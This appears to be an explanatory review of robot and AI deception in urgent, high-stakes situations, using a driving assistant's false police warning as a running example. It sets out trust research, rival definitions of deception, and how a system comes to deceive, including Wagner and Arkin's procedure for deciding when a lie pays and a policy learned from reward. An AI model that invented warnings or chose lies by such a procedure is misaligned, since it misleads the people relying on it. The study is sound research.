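# Robots that deceive people in dangerous, urgent situations, and why this is little studied

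## Robots, trust and urgent decisions

Robot deception occurs when a robot's words, movements or appearance give a person a false belief. It is most dangerous when the person must act at once and a mistake could kill someone. Suppose a driver is rushing a gravely ill friend to hospital, and the car's robotic assistant, which monitors the road, falsely warns of police ahead. The driver cannot see past the next bend and has a few seconds to decide whether to slow down.

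A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in the physical world. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, use the word only for agents with a body, and use "autonomous system" for a wider class that includes purely virtual software. A car with an assistant is a robot even if the assistant only talks, because the car senses the road and carries the driver along it. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, explain that up to Level 2 the human is always driving and fully accountable, even with cruise control and lane centring both switched on. The driver on the way to hospital is therefore accountable for what the car does, while the assistant only advises.

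Human-robot interaction, the field that studies such encounters, combines engineering and psychology to examine how people perceive, work with and respond to robots. Its research on trust covers household assistants, drones, autonomous cars and tour guides, according to *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019).

### Danger and urgency

A situation is high-stakes if a wrong action can cause death, injury or comparable loss. It is time-sensitive if delay makes the outcome worse, even when the time is spent checking a claim. The hospital drive is both, but many situations are only one. A robot that sorts a patient's tablets into daily boxes does high-stakes work, because the wrong tablet can kill, but a nurse usually has time to check the box against the prescription. A fast game is time-sensitive but not high-stakes. Sebo and colleagues had people play a shooting game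 against a robot in one-minute rounds, where a player who hesitated lost only points.

Researchers' labels do not always show whether the situation they studied was dangerous or only urgent. The Georgia Tech thesis *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, for example, covers a problem-solving task and simulated driving, and only the driving has an obvious connection with physical danger.

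Urgency matters mainly because checking a machine's advice takes time and effort. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of how researchers measure trust in machines, notes that people weigh these demands against the benefit of checking. Some experimenters build this trade-off into their studies, for instance by giving participants a 30-second time penalty for every check. A 30-second delay matters little to the nurse with the tablets, but on the hospital drive, the driver may have less time than that to decide.

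### Trust and overtrust

Most researchers in the field use the definition of trust that John Lee and Katrina See gave in their 2004 work on automation. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both uncertainty and vulnerability are necessary. If a driver could see the whole road, they would have no need to trust the assistant about police. They would also have little to lose by believing it if they didn't have to be anywhere.

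Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, put this idea in a form that a robot could compute. They define trust as a person's belief that another party will act to reduce a risk the person has taken on. The person who trusts acts first, as in their usual example, the trust fall, where one player leans backward and relies on a partner to catch them. The risk of leaning back is the loss from being dropped multiplied by the probability of being dropped. The player compares this risk with how much risk they are willing to bear at that moment.

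The same calculation applies to the hospital drive. As an invented example, if slowing down when no police are there adds four minutes, a driver who thinks one warning in twenty is false estimates the risk of heeding one as 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 minutes. That is twelve seconds, which is easily worth accepting. If the assistant actually makes up half its warnings, the risk is two minutes. The trust fall is simpler in one respect, because a player who stays upright risks nothing, while a driver who ignores a true warning may lose just as much time being stopped by the police.

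Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability or honesty warrants. Under one definition that Aroyo and colleagues quote, a person who overtrusts a robot underestimates the chance that it will fail them, the loss they would suffer if it did, or both. The opposite error is undertrust. Walker and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with what the system can do in the situation, rather than for as much or as little trust as possible.

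Most definitions of overtrust compare a person's trust with the machine's capabilities and leave out its honesty. By that standard, an assistant with flawless sensors would deserve complete trust even if it lied about what they detected. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish pragmatic trust in a robot's physical abilities from epistemic trust in the quality of its information. Epistemic trust depends partly on the sender's intentions and integrity, or at least on how people perceive them, since it is doubtful that a robot has intentions. The driver on the way to hospital needs epistemic trust rather than pragmatic trust, because the assistant does not have to steer.

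This kind of trust is also harder to calibrate. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, as they saw how the system performed across bends, speeds and weather. Drivers get much poorer feedback on a false police warning, because a driver who slows down and sees no police may reasonably conclude that the police have moved on.

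### Competence and integrity violations

When people lose trust in a robot, the reason matters. The loss is called a competence violation if the robot seems unable to do its task, and an integrity violation if it seems dishonest or unprincipled. Sebo and colleagues borrow an example from research on people, in which an accountant files a client's taxes wrongly, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. On the hospital drive, the driver sees the same empty road whether the warning about police was a mistake or a lie, so the type of violation depends on what the driver believes caused it. It is a competence violation if the driver believes a sensor mistook a parked van for a patrol car, and an integrity violation if the driver believes the assistant invented the police to make them slow down.

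Psychologists have an explanation for why a single lie should damage trust more than a single mistake. People forgive a mathematician who makes a mistake in addition, because solving one hard problem is strong evidence of ability. But they remember that a student cheated once, and give little weight to all the exams the student took honestly.

Sebo and colleagues tested whether this carries over to robots, with 82 people and a small humanoid robot. Before the third of ten rounds, the robot promised not to immobilise the player's spaceship, but it did so during that round. It then exclaimed to some players that it had hit the wrong button, while others heard it celebrate. In the next round, when players could immobilise the robot in return, 21.4% of those who had heard the excuse did so, compared with 45.0% of those who had heard the celebration. The gap had disappeared by the players' later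 chances, so the experiment is evidence of brief retaliation more than of a lasting grudge. The excuse also did not fully persuade people that the robot had made a mistake. Even players who heard it followed by an apology tended to agree afterwards that the robot had lied to them, with an average rating of about 5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

In a separate laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that integrity violations damaged moral trust more, while competence violations affected trust in the robot's performance. Esterwood and Robert, in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning concern for the person who trusts. An assistant that falsely reported police to keep a frightened driver from crashing might show great benevolence but no integrity. A split between incompetence and dishonesty cannot express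 that combination.

### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Kohn and colleagues catalogued thirty ways of measuring it, mostly questionnaires and records of behaviour, with a few physiological measures such as heart rate. The most often used questionnaire with a citable source has twelve items, some of them about distrust, including whether the system is deceptive. Researchers even more often write their own questions, commonly a single one about how much the participant trusts the system, which makes results hard to compare between studies. Questionnaires are especially hard to use in studies of emergencies, because they either interrupt the time pressure or rely on participants' memory afterwards.

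Measuring behaviour avoids that problem. Researchers can record compliance (following the machine's advice), reliance (leaving it to work without interference), verification, or how long a person takes to decide. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) gave people a second task and let them choose whether to send a delivery robot off alone or drive it by hand. People sent it alone more often when their trust was high, and the trust levels that the researchers inferred partly from these choices matched what people reported.

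Rated trust and behaviour often match less closely. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of an aid that recommended manoeuvres, the correlation between rated trust and compliance was 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other. Squaring those figures shows that rated trust was associated with roughly 35% and 45% of the variation in compliance, which leaves more than half to other causes. Workload may be one, since busy people may go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare. In Sebo and colleagues' game, 60% of the players whose robot celebrated and then denied having pressed the button retaliated at the first chance. That was at least twice the share in any other group, yet these players' questionnaire scores for trust did not differ significantly from the rest.

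Obedience in an emergency is especially hard to interpret. Wagner and colleagues hold that a choice shows trust only if the person recognises an alternative, and someone who follows a robot out of a smoky building may not have noticed another exit. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by asking people why they would comply instead of whether they trusted the robot. They showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions. During a fire alarm, 93% said they would follow a robot with a partly human shape, and 79% said they would follow a small box on wheels. When the robot asked for an identity document, the figures dropped to 25% and 38%. Some of the reasons had little to do with a record of reliability. One was that the larger robot's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman. A driver who brakes at the word "police" may likewise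 be acting on caution or habit, without any opinion about the assistant.

### Vignettes, simulations and live encounters

In a vignette study, people judge a described scene instead of living through it. Rosero and colleagues, whose work Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* summarises, used scenes of robots deceiving people in medical, cleaning and retail work. Vignettes are cheap and can describe events too dangerous or too cruel to stage. Researchers can also state outright that the robot lied and why, which people in real situations seldom know. The method gives good evidence of what people think acceptable but poor evidence of what they would do in a hurry, because they read the vignette without time pressure. The videos of Weerawardhana and colleagues have much the same limitation, since people can say they would follow a robot without facing any danger.

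Simulations require people to act. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had participants find their way through a virtual maze that stood in for an evacuation and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. Virtual reality also provides precise records of what people do. The measures listed in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) include whether a person follows the robot, for how long, and how quickly they get out. Simulations are well suited to isolating a cause because every participant can face the same event at the same moment. However, the stakes are pretend. For example, participants in Esterwood and Robert's simulated factory won and lost points for handling boxes, but the points did not affect their pay.

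Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known live experiment with a physical robot, a mock fire. Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, filled a hallway with artificial smoke and had a robot point the way out. People followed it even when it had led them badly a few minutes earlier. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggested that under time pressure the robot may have become an authority figure, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the smoke, the alarm and the robot's physical presence. Presence alone can matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same instruction came over a video link.

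On-screen results sometimes hold up in person. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, found online that people trusted and relied on a partner less the longer it kept them waiting, over a range of 1 to 20 seconds. They found the same effects face to face with a robot. Simulations can therefore be some guide to behaviour, but researchers cannot assume that a given finding will transfer, especially one about fear.

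Live studies also have limits. They are slow to run, so the groups tend to be small, and most of the volunteers in the mock fire were college students. The danger has to be fake, and participants who suspect this may behave as calmly as people at a screen. No ethics board would let researchers put a dying passenger in a real car and lie to the driver about police. To study how people act on the hospital drive, rather than how they respond to reading about it, researchers have to use a simulator. The time pressure there can be real, but the driver knows that nobody will die.

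## What counts as deception by a robot

When a driver brakes because a machine led them to expect police on an empty road, the machine has caused a false belief. Researchers disagree about whether that alone makes the machine deceptive, and many do not define deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that, in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of the term.

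On the standard philosophical view, set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Deceiving is therefore broader than lying, since a footballer can deceive with a feint and a seller by leaving something out. It also differs from saying something false in a joke, in fiction or by mistake. Danaher points out in *Robot Betrayal* that this view is hard to apply to robots because they might mislead people about whether they have intentions and beliefs. Definitions for robots therefore tend to drop intent or replace it with something an observer can check.

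### Benefit and exploitation

The shortest definition of deception comes from Bond and Robinson's work on its evolution in animals: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin adopted it for robots in *Acting Deceptively* because it covers unintentional acts as well as deliberate ones. For example, a grasshopper that looks like moss and rock does not intend to deceive, but its colouring gives predators false information and helps it survive.

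Wagner and Arkin divide deception into five steps. The deceiver selects a false message and transmits it, and the target receives it, interprets it and acts partly because of it. In their main example, a military robot hides from an enemy soldier in one of three corridors. The soldier gains 10 points by searching the correct corridor and loses 10 by searching a wrong one. If the robot hides in the left corridor and lays tracks leading to another, the real payoffs stay the same, but the soldier chooses as if the reward were where the tracks lead. The robot needs some knowledge of its target to cause this error, since camouflage that relies on colour, for example, will not fool a pursuer that sees in infrared.

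The definition also covers robots that nobody taught to deceive. Wagner and Arkin describe experiments by Floreano and colleagues in which robots' signals evolved through artificial selection. When the robots were genetically dissimilar and selection acted on individuals instead of whole colonies, they began to signal that they were near food when they were not.

The weak point of this definition is the word "benefit". If the assistant on the hospital drive falsely reports police so that the driver will slow down and survive, the driver gains and the assistant may gain nothing. Taken literally, the definition excludes prosocial deception, meant to benefit the person deceived. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) has a similar restriction. It sets intentions aside, but it counts a signal as deceptive only if the receiver's false belief leads to actions that benefit the system. Both definitions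 could cover prosocial deception if achieving a goal counted as a benefit, but then every successful act would benefit the robot, and the condition would exclude very little.

In game theory, Ettinger and Jehiel define deception as choosing actions "to manipulate beliefs so as to take advantage of the erroneous inferences". Under this definition, the deceiver must choose an action because the target will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Wagner and Arkin rejected the definition because it does not fit passive, unintentional cases such as the grasshopper. In *What Should a Robot Do?* (2024), Rogers, Webber and colleagues adopted it for a survey about robots lying to children and older adults. They use "deception" and "lying" interchangeably, and they class a language model's hallucinations, its fluent but false statements, as errors.

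Treating lying and deception as equivalent overlooks true statements that mislead. Suppose a car's driving assistant says, correctly, that police stopped several cars on this road last week. The driver may brake just as hard as if the assistant had invented a patrol car.

### Ulterior motives

Bridewell and Isaac's account of deception in *Reasoning About Deceit* covers such remarks. Conversations have standing norms, which are shared expectations about what the speakers are trying to do. The philosopher Paul Grice described the usual ones as maxims: speakers should give enough information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. On this account, deception occurs when an ulterior motive overrides the norms. The speaker need not say anything false or try to cause a false belief.

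The forms Danaher lists under this account include paltering, which is distracting someone with an irrelevant truth; bullshitting, which is speaking with reckless disregard for whether one's words are true; and pandering, which is bullshitting to flatter an audience. The norms also vary with the conversation. If a friend asks for an opinion of a poem, "you must have put a lot of work into it" is evasive but within the standards of politeness. A driver who asks what is on the road ahead has much stricter expectations.

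A false statement made without an ulterior motive is a misunderstanding that the speakers can clear up. Bridewell and Isaac note that a listener may need to challenge an outright lie, but educate a speaker who honestly holds a false belief. In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, Isaac and Bridewell also emphasise ulterior motives when they classify the mental states of deceptive and ignorant speakers.

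Danaher extends the account from speech to movement and appearance. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to it, and when doing so serves an ulterior end, whether the robot's or someone else's. Danaher thinks a robot can easily have a goal, since even a simple algorithm works towards an output. The more important question is whose goal it is, which Danaher names after Cyrano de Bergerac, the character in Edmond Rostand's play who writes a younger man's love letters for him. The driver on the way to hospital might ask whether a warning serves the driver, the manufacturer or an insurer.

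### A test of behaviour

In 2023 Francis Ward and three colleagues proposed a definition that treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. It uses causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. In the version that Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

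1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. Whether an agent intends a result depends on what it would do if it could get that result another way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

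Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points if it escapes attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

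A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and earns 1 point. If it defends, it looks like the strong majority, so the opponent holds back and the signaller earns 2. Bluffing therefore earns more. The bluff is intentional because its purpose is to prevent an attack: if the opponent would never attack, the weak signaller would earn 3 points by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would stop bluffing. The opponent acts as though it had seen a strong signaller, which is a false belief, and the signaller has observed its own weakness, so all three conditions hold.

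These conditions also hold for the false police warning. The assistant's goal is to lower the car's speed, and it would have no reason to mention police if the driver were certain to slow down anyway. The driver brakes as though a patrol car were in view, and would not have braked on seeing an empty road. The assistant's sensors show that the road is empty.

Because the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can apply it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that checks every possible setting of a small game and blocks deceptive policies during training. They acknowledge that this might be impractical for larger, more realistic problems, and situations on a real road would be among these.

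Under this definition, a driver who brakes from habit at the word "police" counts as believing the warning, even without having considered whether it is true. This suits studies that record behaviour, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "believe". The first condition also requires S to intend T's decision, not T's false belief. If the assistant sounds a chime to make the driver slow down, and the driver wrongly takes it as a warning about police, this counts as deception even though the assistant did not intend the false belief.

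Small changes in a definition's wording also affect what counts as deception. Starace and colleagues adapt the third condition to say that a deceptive algorithm's behaviour would differ if φ were true. Read strictly, their version excludes the bluff in the war game, because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. It would also exclude an assistant that announced police on every road, regardless of what its sensors detected.

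### Whether intent is necessary

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot deceives people if it gives them a false belief, even if nobody intended to deceive them. One example is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Its manufacturers wanted it to remind people of a pet, not to pass for a real seal, but its appearance and behaviour give some people the illusion that it has feelings. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper deny that this is deception, because nobody intended to make people believe the robot is alive.

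The Sharkeys reply with the example of baby dolls, which some carers give to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation. The makers designed the dolls as children's toys, but many of the people who receive them come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed for it. The Sharkeys also cite the philosopher Sissela Bok, who distinguishes lying from deception. Someone who passes on false information because they are misinformed, tired or confused has not lied, but may still have deceived the listener. The Sharkeys judge whether such deception is wrong by the harm it does.

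Definitions that require intent also have trouble with consequences that a designer foresees but does not want. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their test, Bob does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A manufacturer may be in Bob's position if it gives a driving assistant a confident voice to please buyers, knowing that some drivers will think the assistant detects more than it does. The law's wider notion of indirect intent includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. A definition of deception could include indirect intent, but the one Ward and colleagues proposed does not.

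The main argument for requiring intent is that otherwise every misleading error would count as deception. A road sign turned round by the wind would deceive drivers, and so would a fogged windscreen. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a system that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs the system trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the system selects the false report because of its effect on the user.

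*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly holds that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers who cannot show this should be cautious about using the word "deception". By this standard, an assistant that wrongly reports police because its only sensor indicated them is mistaken rather than deceptive.

Shkolnikov suggests a way to look for a deceptive mechanism in the trading example. A system can deny a trade it made or admit to one it did not make, but only the denial protects its gains. If the system favours false denials over false admissions, the advantage of misleading the user probably contributes to its choice. Engineers could adapt the test to the car by checking whether the assistant invents police mainly when the driver is speeding. A sensor that blurs at high speed could produce the same pattern, so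 they would also have to vary whether the assistant is rewarded for slowing the driver.

Tests like these answer the objection that machines can't have intentions because they have no minds. They do not answer the Sharkeys' argument, because the driver's false belief is the same whatever caused it. The wide definition is better for finding hazards, since it includes everything that could make a driver brake unnecessarily. The narrower definitions are more useful for explaining why the assistant misled the driver and how to prevent that.

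### The robot and its makers

Researchers also disagree about who does the deceiving. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi say that a robot cannot technically deceive, that it can only be an instrument of deception, and that only its developers are responsible. They take this view from Sætra's *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021), which compares robots to advanced costumes that a designer wears at a masquerade.

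The comparison works well when a programmer writes the lie, but less well when the robot has learned to mislead without anyone planning it. If the makers are the only possible deceivers and deception requires intent, nobody deceived the driver. Sætra avoids this result by not requiring intent, and holds makers responsible even for actions they could not foresee, because they chose to build a machine that acts unpredictably. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that robots often deceive unintentionally, but limit their review to deliberate acts.

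Other authors distinguish the source of a deception from the responsibility for it. Danaher accepts that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive goals of its own while pursuing a larger one, but expects that in many cases the hidden purpose will be a designer's or manufacturer's. Starace and colleagues hold developers responsible even if they did not know that their algorithm was deceptive, because they have a duty to understand what they build. Shkolnikov compares a language model to someone reading a misleading script aloud, who may deceive the listener even though the strategy came from the script.

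The instrument view is most persuasive as a claim about responsibility. A manufacturer can be held responsible for a deceptive policy it did not devise, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. As a description of the mechanism, the view is incomplete because it does not distinguish deception that a programmer wrote from deception that training produced. Engineers need to know which they are dealing with, since they can delete a false warning that a programmer wrote, but may have to change what the system is rewarded for if training produced it.

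### Types of robot deception

Several authors sort robot deception by type. Danaher divides it by what the deceptive signal is about:

- External-state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial-state deception suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, as when a robot without feelings appears sad.
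- Hidden-state deception conceals an ability or state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

The false police warning is external-state deception. Danaher considers this type important in practice but philosophically ordinary, and uses the word "betrayal" mainly for hidden-state deception.

Danaher also argues that the superficial type is usually not deception. People cannot inspect one another's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence they have, and the same should go for robots. On this view, a signal misleads only if it clashes with the rest of the robot's behaviour. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but people can check whether its gaze follows them or whether it can describe their clothes. This reasoning suits a companion robot that someone lives with for months, but a driver with a few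 seconds to act has no time to check a signal against the robot's other behaviour.

Sætra objects that superficial and hidden states cannot be separated, because showing a quality one lacks involves concealing what one really is. A robot that pauses and holds its chin as if puzzled suggests human deliberation and hides its capacity to answer at once. A robot that fakes pain conceals its immunity to pain. Danaher's examples are meant to show that the two can be separated. The robot with the concealed camera may also have working eyes, and a robot that seems to look at someone may be unable to see.

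Sætra's objection is strongest when a robot conceals a fault. If a dashboard light stays green after the forward sensor fails, it both suggests that the sensor works (superficial-state deception) and conceals that it has failed (hidden-state deception). The objection is weaker for the concealed camera, because a camera makes recordings that somebody can use, whereas a lack of sadness behind a sad face does nothing by itself. Esposito and colleagues side with Sætra and merge the two types into a single category of deception about the robot's own state.

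Sætra also divides deception by its effect into full deception, where a person believes that the robot is not a robot, and partial deception, where the person knows it is a robot but reacts as though it were alive. For example, a driver who knows that the assistant is software may still feel that its worried voice expresses concern. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) focus on this kind of humanlike design and propose four levels of it.

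Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin classify robot deception by target, goal and method, as Esposito and colleagues report. The target is human or non-human. The goal is self-oriented if the deception serves the deceiver and other-oriented if it serves someone else. The method is physical, using the robot's body, or behavioural, using its actions. Together these give eight types. The false police warning has a human target, an other-oriented goal and a behavioural method. The military robot's tracks differ only in having a self-oriented goal.

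Other-oriented deception, which benefits "someone else", conflicts with the definition Arkin had used with Wagner, which requires a benefit to the communicator. If "someone else" can mean anyone, the category is also broader than prosocial deception. It would include a car's false warning that helps only the manufacturer as well as one that saves the driver.

An older distinction from general work on deception is between showing the false and hiding the truth. Esposito and colleagues list three forms of each. Showing the false includes mimicking someone, inventing an alternative reality and diverting attention (decoying). Hiding the truth includes keeping something from being seen (masking), disguising it as something else (repackaging) and obscuring it through confusion (dazzling). A robot can do either without words, for example by following a path that suggests the wrong destination or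 leaving out a gesture that people rely on.

Starace and colleagues report that a deceptive game character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, using true statements and selective framing. A monitor that checked only for false statements would miss nearly all of this deception. In a car, it would catch a false claim that a patrol car was nearby, but not a true but misleading remark about last week's police checks.

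### Six test cases

The definitions classify some cases differently. In each case below, the driver on the way to hospital ends up with a false belief.

- **False alarm:** a faulty sensor mistakes a parked van for a patrol car.
- **Invented fact:** the assistant's language model produces a sentence about police at the next junction, with no data behind it.
- **Exaggerated warning:** a programmer has made the assistant call a slight risk of ice "severe", knowing that this is untrue, so that drivers will slow down.
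- **Learned policy:** the assistant earned rewards in training whenever drivers slowed down, and it learned that inventing hazards works.
- **Silence:** the assistant's log shows that its forward sensor has failed, but it does not tell the driver.
- **False police warning:** the sensors report an empty road, and the assistant reports police to make the driver slow down for safety's sake.

| Case | False communication that benefits the communicator | Actions chosen to exploit wrong inferences | Ulterior motive overrides norms | Causal-game definition | False belief is enough |
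|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invented fact | Not usually | No | Only if it serves a further end | No | Yes |
| Exaggerated warning | Only if the maker gains | Yes, by the programmer | Yes, by the programmer | Yes, by the programmer | Yes |
| Learned policy | Yes, if reward is a benefit | Yes, if learning counts as choosing | Yes, if seeking reward is a motive | Yes | Yes |
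| Silence | Only if silence communicates and the maker gains | Only if someone chose it to keep the driver relying on the car | Only if it serves a further end | Only if someone chose it for its effect on the driver | Yes |
| False police warning | No, if only the driver gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions, but Rogers and colleagues and Starace and colleagues both explicitly exclude hallucinations, such as the invented fact. Still, a model with no information about the road gives an answer that does not depend on whether police are there, so by the behavioural test it does not believe its own statement. The statement would be deception if the model also intended to influence the driver. If training rewarded the model for sounding certain because certainty makes drivers comply, inventing the fact would become a learned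 policy. On Bridewell and Isaac's account, it could also count as bullshitting if, to keep customers, the maker preferred a confident answer to an honest "I don't know".

Only the Sharkeys' definition counts the false alarm as deception. An incident register that used it would group a false alarm from a dirty lens with an invented patrol car, and would have to record the cause separately. A register that required intent would omit the false alarm, although the driver lost just as much time. The classification also affects what the maker owes the driver afterwards. The maker would naturally repair the sensor after a false alarm, but that would not stop the assistant from inventing patrol cars.

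Whether a car's silence is deceptive under the narrower definitions depends on why the car was silent. One manufacturer may never have thought of adding an alert, while another may have removed it because drivers who saw it took their cars back to the dealer. Drivers would notice no difference, so only design records or the engineers' testimony could show which car was deceptive. Danaher's definition is also hard to apply to silence because it requires the robot to use a signal. A green light that stays on is clearly a signal, but silence is one only if drivers have reason to expect an alert.

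The definitions also differ on failed attempts to deceive. If the driver ignores the false police warning, condition 2 of the causal-game definition is not met, and Sætra would call the warning deceptive behaviour but not deception. Ettinger and Jehiel's definition describes how the deceiver chooses an action, so an unsuccessful lie can still qualify. An experimenter who counts lies told will therefore find more deception than one who counts people fooled, even with the same robot and drivers.

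These choices affect both law and research. The European Union's AI Act, as Starace and colleagues summarise it, bans systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A court that looked for a human plan would treat the learned policy differently from one that looked only at what the system did. Esposito and colleagues reviewed only studies of behaviour that researchers had deliberately programmed, and excluded accidental and emergent deception. The 16 studies they found can help predict how people react to the exaggerated warning or the false police warning, but none involves a robot that learned to mislead without instruction.

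## How a robot comes to deceive someone

A driving assistant could give a false police warning in three ways. A programmer could write the warning and the condition that triggers it. The assistant could run a procedure that works out when a lie would be useful and picks a suitable one. Or training could reward the assistant for slowing drivers down, and it could learn to invent police reports without anyone programming it to.

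### Scripted deception

A scripted lie needs only a trigger and a false signal. Shim and Arkin (2015) cite a physical-therapy system that showed patients a reading lower than the force they were exerting, so they pushed harder and gained more from the exercise.

A scripted robot can also respond to what a person does. The robot in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) imitates street sellers who offer a customer a cone and pull it away as the customer reaches for it. Its designers studied the sellers' tricks, turned them into movement routines and built a special attachment so the robot could dodge quickly without hurting anyone. Software tracks the customer's hand, but the designers chose every trick.

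A script can fail in situations its programmer didn't foresee. For example, someone thinking of ordinary speeding might program the assistant to warn of police whenever the car is over the limit and the road is empty. The same code would run on the hospital drive, because it doesn't take passengers into account.

### Choosing when to deceive

Wagner and Arkin designed a procedure for a robot that deceives only occasionally and must recognise when to do so. The procedure starts from an outcome matrix, a table that lists each party's possible actions and gives both parties a score for every combination. It then measures two properties of the matrix, both taken from a psychological theory of how people affect one another's rewards.

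Dependence measures how much the other party's actions affect the robot's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction* (Wagner and Arkin, 2008) illustrates it with a chemical spill, where one robot cleans up while a person steers another to rescue the injured. If rescuers must clean the victims before moving them, neither party can succeed alone. With a chemical that doesn't require this, each could work separately.

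Correspondence is how closely the two parties' scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (complete conflict) to 1 (complete agreement).

Both measures use three quantities, calculated separately for each party. B is the change in a party's average score when that party switches action, P is the change when the other party switches, and J is the part that depends on the particular combination. The signs matter, so the calculation must subtract the actions in the same order throughout. With 1 for the robot and 2 for the other party:

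dependence of the robot = (P₁² + J₁²) / (B₁² + P₁² + J₁²)

correspondence = 2(B₁P₂ + B₂P₁ + J₁J₂) / (B₁² + P₁² + J₁² + B₂² + P₂² + J₂²)

For Wagner and Arkin, a situation warrants deception if dependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another. They reason that a robot gains nothing by misleading someone whose choice does not affect it, and that the truth serves both parties if they want the same result. By "warrants" they mean that a lie would benefit the robot, not that it would be right.

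Wagner and Arkin used thresholds of 0.49 and −0.33. (One version of their paper prints the first as 0.66, which would exclude their own example of pure competition, where dependence is 0.5.) The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, scores 0.8 and −0.8 and passes. A situation in which both parties do best by cooperating scores 0.5 and 1 and fails on the second.

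If the situation passes the test, the robot chooses a false belief to give the other party. It finds which of the other party's actions would hurt the robot most, lowers that action's score in the other party's half of the matrix, and raises the scores of the alternatives. Wagner and Arkin call the result the induced matrix. In their corridor example, the false tracks are meant to make the soldier act on this matrix.

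To find a signal that will produce this belief, the robot goes through a list of false signals and uses a model of the other party to predict the effect of each. In hide-and-seek, the model links the hider's position to heat, sound and tracks. When all three point to the right-hand corridor, the hider expects the seeker to assign a 93% probability to that corridor and about 3% to each of the other two. The robot sends the signal whose predicted effect comes closest to the induced matrix, then acts on the true matrix.

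The designer still supplies much, including the scores, the thresholds and the list of false signals. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that how a robot might learn to deceive is still an open question.

### The hide-and-seek experiments

Wagner and Arkin first tried the situation test on 1,000 matrices of random numbers. 19.1% passed, and a simulated robot that deceived in those cases scored significantly higher overall than one that never deceived, even when its lies worked only 80% of the time. The 19.1% depends on how they generated the numbers, so it does not show how often a lie would help a robot in real situations.

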